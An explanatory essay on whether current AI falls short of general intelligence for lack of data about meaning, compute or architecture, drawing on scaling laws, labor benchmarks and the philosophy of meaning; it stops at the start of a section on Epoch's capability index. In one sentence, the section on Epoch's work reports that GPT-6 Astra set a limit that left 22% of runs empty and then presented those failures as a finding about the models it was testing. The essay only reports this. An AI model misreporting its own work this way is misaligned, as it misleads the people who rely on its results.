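# What separates current AI from general intelligence: missing data about meaning, compute, or architecture

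## What the gap is, and what data, compute and architecture mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's. The systems closest to it in late 2026 are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. They learn from enormous collections of text, and increasingly of images and sound, and can then write, program and operate other software. Researchers disagree about what these systems still lack. One answer is data about meaning. People write to communicate something, but their text reaches the model without a record of what they meant. Another answer is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. A third is architecture, meaning the model's design or how it learns.

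An example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) illustrates the answer about information. A builder shouts "Slab!" and his assistant brings him a slab. The shouted word is the form of the message, which anyone could observe and write down. Its intended meaning is "bring me a slab". The assistant infers this meaning from context, including the half-built wall, the pile of slabs and the habits of the site. In another context, the same shout could be a warning that a slab is slipping off a crane. A model given only a transcript of the shout gets the same word in both cases. A written description of the site would also give it some of the context.

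### How a language model learns

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long calculation that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are its parameters. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the largest current models have roughly five trillion parameters.

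Training starts with random parameters. Suppose the text runs "the builder shouted for another" and the next word is "slab". If the model gives "slab" a probability of 25%, its loss (its error) on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 50% the loss would be 0.69. The training program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes it. It repeats this over tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, by Patel's estimate. This stage is called pretraining, and its loss depends only on the probability the model gives the next token and has no term for builders or their intentions.

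The model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and recomputes the list at each layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list for "slab" therefore differs between a text about a building site and a recipe for chocolate. These lists are the model's internal representations. A representation is anything that stands for something else, such as a sentence or an image. Engineers don't choose what the individual numbers stand for.

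A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training addresses this using demonstrations written by people, people's preferences between competing answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. For the checkable tasks, labs use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, a checker identifies the successes, and training makes those more probable. Patel describes this as using compute to manufacture data. It works only if the model already has some chance of success, which is one reason labs also pay many experts to write out examples of their work.

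The architecture determines which calculations a model performs and how they connect. The model recipe consists of the architecture, the starting values of the parameters, the rule for updating them and the other training settings, but not the data.

### Counting compute and predicting error

For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, a standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

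When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N is the number in use. The estimate covers a single pass over the training text and leaves out the many attempts of reinforcement learning and the computation needed to run the finished model.

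A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one in 2022, in a paper known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, using more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss per token on text that the model did not train on.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. After "the builder shouted for another", both "slab" and "brick" are reasonable, and no amount of skill removes the uncertainty.
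- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having a finite number of parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from having finite data.

Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For the model with 70 billion parameters, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to a loss of about 1.94.

Because the terms add, a larger model can make up for missing data only to a limited degree. Reaching a given loss with the least compute requires balancing N and D so that the size term is b/a, or about 0.82, times the data term. If N then grows without limit, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its original value without raising the total loss. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, D can fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and argues from it that size alone cannot explain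 how people manage with so much less text.

L measures error in predicting tokens, and the formula doesn't include a way to convert that error into the ability to do a job. The constants hold only for one model recipe and one body of text, so people who hope for a better architecture or better data are partly hoping for better constants.

### What counts as general intelligence

Whether a weakness is part of the gap depends on how general intelligence is defined, and the field has no agreed definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts proposed definitions by the range of tasks they cover and by whether a system must already be able to do those tasks or only be able to learn them. Three of the definitions it quotes lead to quite different lists of weaknesses.

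- OpenAI's charter asks for autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The gap is then whatever paid work machines cannot yet do, physical work included. Wasteful training is no defect here, since, as Patel points out, a lab can spread its cost over billions of sessions.
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) ask for the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". On this view an uneven profile is itself a gap: brilliance at mathematics does not make up for poor judgment elsewhere.
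- François Chollet (2019) equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how readily a system gains new skills, given what it had built in and how much experience it has had. The gap is then mostly one of sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

Chollet's definition is the hardest to test with a score. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the foundation he co-founded, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, which is strong evidence of skill with new puzzles. But the definition also depends on how much experience the system had beforehand. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks labs have mostly broadened and improved the data.

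Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and their co-authors want to drop the idea of general intelligence. They argue that people seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, plays far worse than an ordinary chess program. They also argue that no machine could be good at everything, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning algorithm beats the others when performance is averaged over all possible problems. In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the capacity to learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and to learn useful things that humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system learns.

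Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but it weakens his argument less than they suggest. The theorem averages over every conceivable problem, and most of these have no pattern. The tasks people care about share a lot of structure, so a system can still handle a broad range of them.

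Recent evidence from at least one field also counts against their practical prediction that specialists will beat generalists. On RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, the general-purpose Claude Fable 5.2 did better than most systems built specifically for robots, according to the Anthropic announcement quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

How we define general intelligence influences which remedy we favor. Buying more expert data seems sensible if the standard is the ability to do paid work. But if the standard is speed of learning, buying data looks like a way around the problem, and the solution seems to be a better learner. Goldfeder and colleagues, for example, recommend particular kinds of architecture.

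### Where systems stand in December 2026

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct measure of the economic standard. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median of 11.5 hours of human work and $200 per project, across fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The index leaves out physical labor and work that involves dealing directly with clients, so even a perfect score would not be enough to meet the standard in OpenAI's charter.

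When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. That is the highest score as of early December. Some of the earlier rise came from changes in the test conditions, including more compute per project, which improved results without further training. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes larger budgets (up to $150 a project, from $30 at launch), a full desktop with professional software, and a second agent that criticizes the first one's work until it improves.

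The failures show what kind of gap remains. At launch, evaluators found amateurish quality in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete work in 35.7%. By the summer, Fable 5 could redesign an engagement ring in 3D, but the prongs were too crude for a jeweller to deliver. When asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 made an attractive one with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been based on was malformed. Long projects were no harder than short ones. Models finished hours' worth of digital art or code in minutes but still could not transcribe music. An automated judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.25%. The Center for AI Safety attributes the difference to the judge's trouble opening and inspecting files in professional software.

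Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried its own staff's tasks. As Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report, the best two models met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding, and worse where the task called for judgment. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. In a November round with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of overall capability, no model met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

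None of this looks like a lack of raw ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick tries to identify what is still missing. He takes AGI to mean matching most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He asked it to make a fun version of a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, but the first version was joyless, the second was a children's game with bells, and the model noticed neither problem until he complained. Mollick could not tell whether the cause was a difference in taste, a vague request or a weakness in the AI.

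### Three claims that pass as "a data problem"

If the request was vague, the model lacked information. Saying that such failures "come from the data" can mean three different things, each of which calls for a different remedy.

- There is too little data. The records are of the right sort, and more of them would help. This is the B/D^b term of the scaling law.
- The data are of the wrong kind. The world has plenty of text about rings and far fewer recordings of jewellers at work in 3D software. The remedy is to collect different records, and labs spend billions of dollars a year on doing so.
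- The data lack a variable that nobody recorded. The transcript has "Slab!" and no trace of what the builder wanted.

The claim about an unrecorded variable is the strongest of these, because more of the same data cannot supply the variable. Suppose "Slab!" always means "bring me a slab" on one building site and is always a warning on another. If the transcripts contain only the shouts, the two sites produce identical transcripts, and no learner of any size or design could tell which site a transcript came from. In the scaling law, any uncertainty this causes about the next word is part of E, which increasing N or D cannot reduce. Recording more about the situation might reduce it.

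That argument works only if the transcripts record nothing but what was said. If they also mention that the assistant walked over to the pile or jumped out of the way, the meaning can be recovered. Ordinary text is full of such clues, and how much they reveal is an empirical question.

It is seldom clear which claim explains a real failure. One of Epoch's tasks was to design a graphic, and Fable 5.1 had many examples of the institute's style to work from. It still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's own designer made a clean one. A shortage of examples was probably not the cause. The cluttered chart could mean that the examples lacked the designers' reasons for their choices, or that the model was poor at learning from examples, which would be a fault of the recipe.

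### What "the bottleneck" means

The usefulness of data, compute and architecture also depends on how they combine. A larger model helps little without more training data, reinforcement learning uses compute to generate data, and a new architecture may use data that the old one could not. So "the bottleneck" can only mean the input whose improvement would help a particular system most.

The scaling law implies that the bottleneck depends on a model's current size and amount of training data. For the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 0.029, and doubling the parameters lowers it by about 0.018. Both changes require the same compute, so data is the bottleneck. For a model with one billion parameters and the same data, size is the bottleneck, because doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.074, while doubling the data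 still lowers it by 0.029.

The question is harder for frontier systems, because labs change everything at once. Patel argues that data drives most of the progress. He notes that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and that a competitor can copy data by querying a rival's public service, while training tricks stay hidden. The short lag does suggest that secret tricks do not keep the leaders ahead. But the leader needed its compute and design to produce the answers that a follower copies, so the lag is weak evidence about which input mattered most to the leader's progress.

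## The case that training data leave out what people meant

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument that current AI lacks data about meaning, so this section combines parts of it from different authors.

1. People produce text to convey something to somebody. The philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of meaning on this idea in *Meaning* (1957).
2. A text preserves the form of what they said, but not the intention behind it or most of the situation. The computer scientist Jared Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, argues that the material models see leaves our meanings under-specified.
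3. A system that learns only from form can model only form. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended this claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020).
4. General competence requires knowing what the form was for. The cognitive scientist Danielle Perszyk (2025), in *Useful General Intelligence*, holds that human intelligence is general because people infer "the existence of other minds".
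5. So current AI lacks information, and neither a larger model nor a better design can supply it.

None of these authors draws the conclusion in that form, and some of them recommend other remedies.

Grice's claim is mainly conceptual. It analyzes what it is to mean something, so an experiment could hardly overturn it. How much of the underlying intention and situation a text preserves is an empirical question. The claim about learners is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Bender and Koller argue for it from definitions, but researchers can also measure what a given model extracts from a body of text. The claim about general competence is empirical if competence means success at paid work, but conceptual if general intelligence involves understanding other people by definition. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the disputes over these systems to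 deep philosophical disagreements about language and cognition, which would explain why better models have not ended the disputes.

### What a speaker means

Grice started from two uses of the word "mean". Spots on a child's skin mean measles whether or not anyone is trying to communicate. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full only because the conductor uses them to tell the driver so. Grice explained the bell by the conductor's intentions. In the version of his definition that Michael Timothy Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, quotes, a speaker means something by an utterance exactly when the speaker intends that

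- the audience come to believe it,
- the audience recognize this intention, and
- the audience believe it because they recognize the intention.

Grice used two examples to show why he needed all of this. Suppose a man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. Because the man hides his intention, he has not told the detective anything. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to know that John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever he intended. Grice counts this as showing her that John is dead rather than telling her.

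An order is meant to produce an action. When the builder calls "Slab!", he intends his assistant to bring a slab because the assistant recognizes that the builder wants one.

The definition refers to states of mind, and people can write the same words with different states of mind. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice imagined a teacher writing a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the student has excellent English and attends tutorials regularly. Both remarks are praise, but the reader wonders why a teacher who could say more has said so little, and concludes that the student is bad at philosophy. A collection of text that includes the letter contains that judgment only if someone wrote it down elsewhere, or if other documents show what the hiring committee did next.

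### Symbols defined by other symbols

A system that learns only from text also never encounters the things that words refer to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which discusses programs that manipulate symbols by rules based only on their shapes. Such a program could use "slab" correctly, but only a human reader would connect the word to slabs.

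Harnad illustrated the problem with an attempt to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition consists of more characters that have to be looked up. An adult who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on what they know about the world and about languages, as scholars have done to decipher ancient scripts. Someone with no first language would only get from one set of characters to another.

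Harnad's proposed solution begins with the senses. A learner stores traces of what it has perceived and learns to detect the features that separate one category from another, such as horses from other animals. It attaches names to these categories and can then learn from words. A child who can recognize horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a striped horse, can pick out a zebra at first sight. Harnad therefore requires direct experience for a basic set of words and allows descriptions to supply the rest. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) describes a related view, held by researchers who emphasize perception, that we learn many facts about water from language but get the core of the concept from interacting with water.

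Language models partly fit Harnad's description, because the tokenizer gives each token an arbitrary code number. If engineers shuffled these numbers before training, the model would learn just as well. But it would learn to converse, which Harnad's dictionary story gives no reason to expect. Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, accepts that the models work with relations among empty symbols but stresses that they still learn to talk. Taniguchi (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, goes further and argues that people collectively encode their grounded representations in language, and that a model can reconstruct the structure of those representations from it.

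### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and something outside language that a speaker uses it to communicate. In their best-known argument, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

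The octopus does well at small talk. If A describes a sunset, it sends the kind of reply that B used to send. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks how B's own attempt went. The octopus has seen "rope" and "coconut" in many messages but does not know what they refer to, so it cannot follow the instructions. It might go undetected if it replies with a compliment, since B often complimented A. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and begs for advice on using them. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, and no earlier exchange contains a reply that would help.

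Bender and Koller argue that more messages of the same kind would not fix this, because the octopus has the expressions but never sees them paired with what A and B use them for.

They limit this claim to systems that learn only by predicting strings of symbols. As Moore notes, they allow that a model could acquire meaning if it grounds words in images. In their view, nobody could learn what Java programs do from the source code alone, but public code also includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input, and a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. They also count human labels that mark one sentence as following from another as extra information.

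These allowances cover much of how labs build models in 2026. The leading models learn from images, and in reinforcement learning a checker runs their code against tests. The strict version of the argument therefore does not apply to them, and its supporters have to argue that this grounding is too limited.

The bear example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the octopus had listened to only two people, who had never discussed fighting off a bear. A model trained on a large part of the web has learned from survival manuals and the writing of park rangers, and it can give A sensible advice. A defender of Bender and Koller could reply that the model is passing on what the rangers understood. But if every good answer a model could have learned from text counts as borrowed, no system trained on text could pass the test.

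Learning from form is also different from modeling only form. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that next-token prediction shapes a model without determining what goes on inside it. The post cites Anthropic research which found that Claude predicts where a line of text will break by representing the relevant quantities as spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and rotating them. This is more elaborate than a table of which words follow which, but a line break is itself a feature of the text, so the example cannot show that a model represents anything beyond form.

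A better reason to expect this is that people's intentions affect what they write. A builder who wants a slab and a builder who is shouting a warning will probably say different things next. A model that can tell them apart will predict those words better, so training pushes models to learn the difference wherever the text contains clues.

### Reference, convention and intention

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "meaning", which can refer to at least three things. Suppose the builder tells his assistant, "That slab is cracked."

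- The reference of "that slab" is the particular object in front of him.
- The conventional sense of the sentence is what any English speaker could get from the words, namely that some slab has a crack in it.
- The builder's intention may be that the assistant should fetch another slab.

The argument about missing data is weakest for the conventional meanings of words. Conventions are regularities in the way many people use words, and a huge collection of text is a record of that use. Moore even rejects the premise that how we use words is separate from what we mean by them.

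The case is stronger for reference, because transcripts don't contain the objects that words refer to, such as slabs. But people refer to many things that they know only through words. Nobody alive has met Julius Caesar, but we can still talk about him because we have joined a practice that began with people who had met him. Philosophers can dispute whether a language model joins that practice in the same way, but the answer would not change what the model does. Its ability to tell a cracked slab from a sound one would affect its work, and pictures can teach some of that.

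The argument is strongest when applied to intention. A builder who says "That slab is cracked" may want a replacement or may be complaining about the supplier. The sentence has the same conventional meaning in both cases, so the assistant could not tell which the builder intends just by knowing English perfectly.

Different senses of "meaning" are easy to confuse. Harnad's dictionary example supports a claim about what words refer to, but the argument about general competence depends mainly on what people intend. Proving that text cannot supply reference would not show that a model will misunderstand what its users want.

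### How much the record omits

Moore thinks models can learn meaning but have little data on much of what people use to interpret one another, such as physical surroundings, shared history and culture. In one of his examples, a picture shows a finger pointing at a block in a tower, and the question is whether you can remove that block without bringing the tower down. He expected a model trained only on text and still images to answer badly. He also points out that people in Western countries associate earlier events with the left and later ones with the right, although the language does not specify this. He proposed testing whether models share this association by giving them phrases such as "one day after" and arranging the possible answers in either direction.

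Moore holds that a listener understands an utterance if it calls up an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended. On this view, someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood. This ties understanding to representational alignment, which is how closely the structure of two systems' representations matches, such as whether they treat the same things as similar. It is separate from aligning an AI's goals with human values. Good answers are then necessary evidence of understanding but may not be enough, so researchers may also have to examine the model's internal representations.

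According to VoiceRank's notes on his conversation with the interviewer Tim Scarfe, Jeff Beck, a computational neuroscientist who founded the company Noumenal Labs, holds that brains build probabilistic models of the world from sensory experience and that language is a thin, lossy summary of those models. If so, we should expect text to omit a great deal. Beck cites work by Markus Meister showing that people put out only about 10 bits of information per second, a tiny fraction of what they take in. At that rate, an hour of talking conveys 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, far less than a photograph on a phone.

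That figure is a limit on what one person can convey in an hour. A training corpus combines the output of millions of people who describe the same world, and one person may include what another leaves out. So the corpus could still contain a good account of how slabs break. It is much less likely to contain what one builder wanted on a particular morning, because few other people could have written that down. Beck's argument is therefore more convincing about individual intentions than about general knowledge of the world.

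Beck also argues that nobody can separate a person's beliefs from their goals by observing behavior alone. If the assistant ignores the pile of slabs, he may not want to help, or he may think the shout was a warning. This seems to support the idea that intentions are missing from the data, but it also weakens the case for the proposed remedy, because even video of every building site in the world would leave some intentions unclear.

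People also have to infer what others mean from what they say and do, and they usually manage. Bennett suggests that we assume other people have feelings and preferences like our own, which rules out many possible explanations of what they do. At least part of that assumption probably comes from how humans are built, and if so, more recordings would not supply that part.

### Whether generality depends on other minds

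Perszyk, who works at Amazon's AGI lab in San Francisco, makes the most direct case that general intelligence grows out of understanding other minds. In an interview with Eagleman (2026), *What does alignment look like in a society of AIs?*, she says that infants infer that other people have minds and then make use of them, as when a baby points at something and an adult names it. A name makes a concept more stable and easier to use, which matters especially for concepts nobody can see, such as justice. In her 2025 talk, Perszyk proposed that the idea of a mind was the first placeholder concept, a variable that could stand for anything, and that generalization began there. Language models, she said, "don't understand that words refer to things that minds make up".

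Perszyk uses "communicative drive" to mean a compulsion to align our representations with other people's. When two people notice a misunderstanding, one can adopt the other's perspective or create something, such as a word or a theory, that gets the other to see things differently. She thinks many new concepts come from this friction.

*Alignment is the solution, not the problem*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), developed the idea into "Communicative Drive Theory". The speaker was probably Perszyk, since the phrase is hers and ICLR (2026) listed her among the invited speakers at its workshop on representational alignment. According to the talk's abstract, infants come to treat minds as the hidden causes of communicative behavior. As people try to align with one another, the representations that survive are those they can compress, interpret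 and share. In this account, cultural technologies amplify the process, knowledge accumulates, and intelligence emerges from whole populations.

Perszyk told Eagleman that this is "just a theory at this point", and the research on children does little to distinguish it from rival theories. Lancaster University's *New paper on toddler's communicative intentions* describes how children in their second year reach, point, and give or hold out objects to share interest, get help and provide information. They clearly have communicative goals very early, but those goals may not be what makes human intelligence general. An earlier ICLR workshop talk, *Aligning to learn*, offers some evidence against the need for special data. It reported that children seem to align systems such as words and images when they learn labels, and that the natural environment contains the information needed to do so without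 supervision. A machine might be able to use that information too.

Bennett is harsher about language models. He adapts Grice's definition so that a speaker means something only if they intend the listener to interpret the situation with a symbol roughly equivalent to their own. Two people's symbols are roughly equivalent if similar feelings, experiences and preferences go with them. Bennett concludes that a language model means nothing by its output, since it has no feelings. He compares it to a mirror that reflects our own writing. His conclusion follows from his definition, which makes feelings part of meaning and so settles the question before anyone examines what a model can do. Bennett grants that the meaning people read into a model's output can be useful.

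### The step to general intelligence

The argument is weakest here, because if output can be useful without the model meaning anything by it, a system might also be broadly competent without meaning anything. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), expects specialized models to help find cures for rare diseases even if they don't know what disease is. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, criticizes a *Nature* commentary which argues that AGI has already arrived, since language models show enough breadth and depth by the standard we apply to people. Anyone who accepts that standard has to either reject the idea that general intelligence needs a further grasp of what people meant or accept that the models already have it.

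*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that can observe the full state of their environment and whose choices involve no randomness. If such an agent performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a world model, meaning a good estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the agent's action. By analogy, an agent that succeeds at many tasks involving people probably needs a model of how people respond. But the theorem gives only limited support for this, because it assumes full observation and people's intentions are hidden. The theorem also does not establish whether the agent got its model from better data or from a better way of learning.

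For paid work, a modest version of the step is plausible. Clients often leave out part of what they want, and an agent that guesses badly will disappoint them, as may have happened with Mollick's literature course. But no training set could contain a future client's wishes, so the agent has to infer them or ask. Training can provide practice at this, with many cases that pair what people said with what they turned out to want. Perszyk asks for something similar when she calls for data on how people and agents interact.

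Data alone might not be enough, however. Bennett proposes simulating feelings and changing the training objective to favor "weak" representations, which apply to as many situations as possible. In his example of an object in a hall of mirrors, a good learner uses one symbol for the object in every reflection, while a poor learner uses a separate symbol for each. In February 2023 he asked Bing Chat about a little-known person whose jobs and hobbies appeared on different websites, and it concluded that several people shared the name. A record of what the websites' writers meant might have helped, but so might a better way of combining the information already there.

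Moore recasts the debate as a question about how efficiently different approaches learn. According to Summify's *Why AI Agents Don't Actually Understand You*, a summary of a later interview, Perszyk also thinks aligning AI's representations with ours may require changing the architecture.

The claim that neither size nor design can help is safe only in extreme cases, such as the two building sites with identical transcripts. In other cases, a larger or better-designed model may recover more of what people meant from the same words.

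## The case that compute is the bottleneck

People who see compute as the bottleneck expect larger models to recover more of what people meant without being designed to. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, makes the best-known argument for relying on computation. It looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Within a single project, a researcher does best by building in human knowledge, such as rules of thumb about chess positions. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and a simple method that can use it overtakes the handcrafted one. In 1997, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

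Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are too complex to program by hand. He concluded that researchers should build in only methods that can discover things like space, objects and other agents, instead of their own ideas about them. This counts against designing a special module for understanding people, but it doesn't imply that text contains everything those methods would need to discover.

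Research on scaling laws gave researchers a way to forecast the gains from more compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and compute grow, while details such as the number of layers matter little. They estimated that ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%, and advised spending most extra compute on larger models. In the Chinchilla paper of 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected that advice. They found that the training text should grow as fast as the model, so making the best use of more compute also requires more data. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on less than a quarter of the text, using about the same compute.

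### A few inputs, scaled together

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a co-author of the 2020 paper, still holds the view. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, in February 2026 that his hypothesis had not changed since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Clever new techniques don't matter very much, he said, and only about seven things do:

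- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long training lasts
- an objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two technical conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable

Amodei claims that the known ingredients are enough if labs use more of all of them. He does not claim that compute alone suffices, since two of the seven ingredients are about data. His main example is about breadth of data. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and models of that period that got better at one kind of text did not get much better at others. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web, and skills began to carry over. Amodei recalls that when he gave a model a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the list by doing a rough linear regression, although it had never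 seen that exact task.

He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course. Labs began with math contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of task. He says the aim is to reach the point where skills generalize, rather than to teach every skill. He sees a 90% chance of having "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. The little doubt he has about the technology itself is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

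Sutton himself is not convinced that language models are the method his essay called for. As Patel paraphrases the objection, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and custom-built exercises to learn Excel. One can accept the bitter lesson and still think labs are scaling the wrong method.

### Compute after pretraining

Labs now also use compute for reinforcement learning, which lets a model practice, and for longer reasoning at run time, when the model writes out pages of working before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first major model to rely on both.

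OpenAI published two charts with o1, showing its accuracy on a math contest against the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute and of run-time compute. Both were roughly straight lines. A hundredfold increase in run-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about a third to two thirds. Because the second slope is about half the first, reinforcement learning compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from run-time compute.

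Reinforcement learning still offered large gains for little compute, because labs had used so little of it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had until then used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In its example, a lab spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the lab could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. This is a compute multiplier of roughly ten, meaning that equal performance takes about a tenth of the compute. Epoch warns that the figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

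A lab pays to train a model once, but it pays for run-time compute every time someone uses the model.

### Why reading intentions might come with scale

On the compute view, nobody has to supply the skill of understanding people separately. Robert Wright makes part of this case in an excerpt from his book *The God Test* (Fortune, 2026). He points out that nobody gives a language model a dictionary, yet by the end of training it has a subtle way of representing what words mean. He quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped found the field, said that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge but "it wasn't put in by people".

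The computer scientist Jacob Andreas extended the idea from words to writers in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), arguing that a model predicts the rest of a document better if it infers what the author believes and wants.

The size of the reduction in loss helps explain why a model might learn to infer a speaker's intention late. Suppose a building site's log records each shout of "Slab!" and the word that followed. When the builder wanted a slab, the next word was "here" 90% of the time and "run" 10% of the time. When he was shouting a warning, the proportions were reversed. If both cases are equally common, a model that ignores his intention can do no better than give each word a 50% probability, for a loss of 0.69. A model that works out his intention from earlier entries has an average loss of 0.33 on that word, which is about 0.37 lower.

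If only one token in 10,000 is like this, the average loss over the whole text falls by less than 0.00004. Grammar and common phrases affect nearly every sentence, so a small model lowers its loss more by using its limited capacity on those. A larger model can also learn rarer patterns. On this account, the ability to read intentions should improve with scale even if the training text stays the same, and a large gain in a skill people care about could appear as only a tiny fall in average loss.

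The argument fails where the earlier entries hold no clue to what the builder wanted, since no amount of compute would help there. Modeling an author is also different from helping a user. Until post-training directs the skill toward helping, a model that recognizes a confused customer may write more of what such a customer would write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports "substantial improvements in understanding user intent", but it also describes the model as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the improvement may not have come from scale alone.

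### The record so far

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest measure of progress. Epoch estimates the difficulty of several dozen benchmarks and the capability of each model by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. In the version used for the figures below, Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

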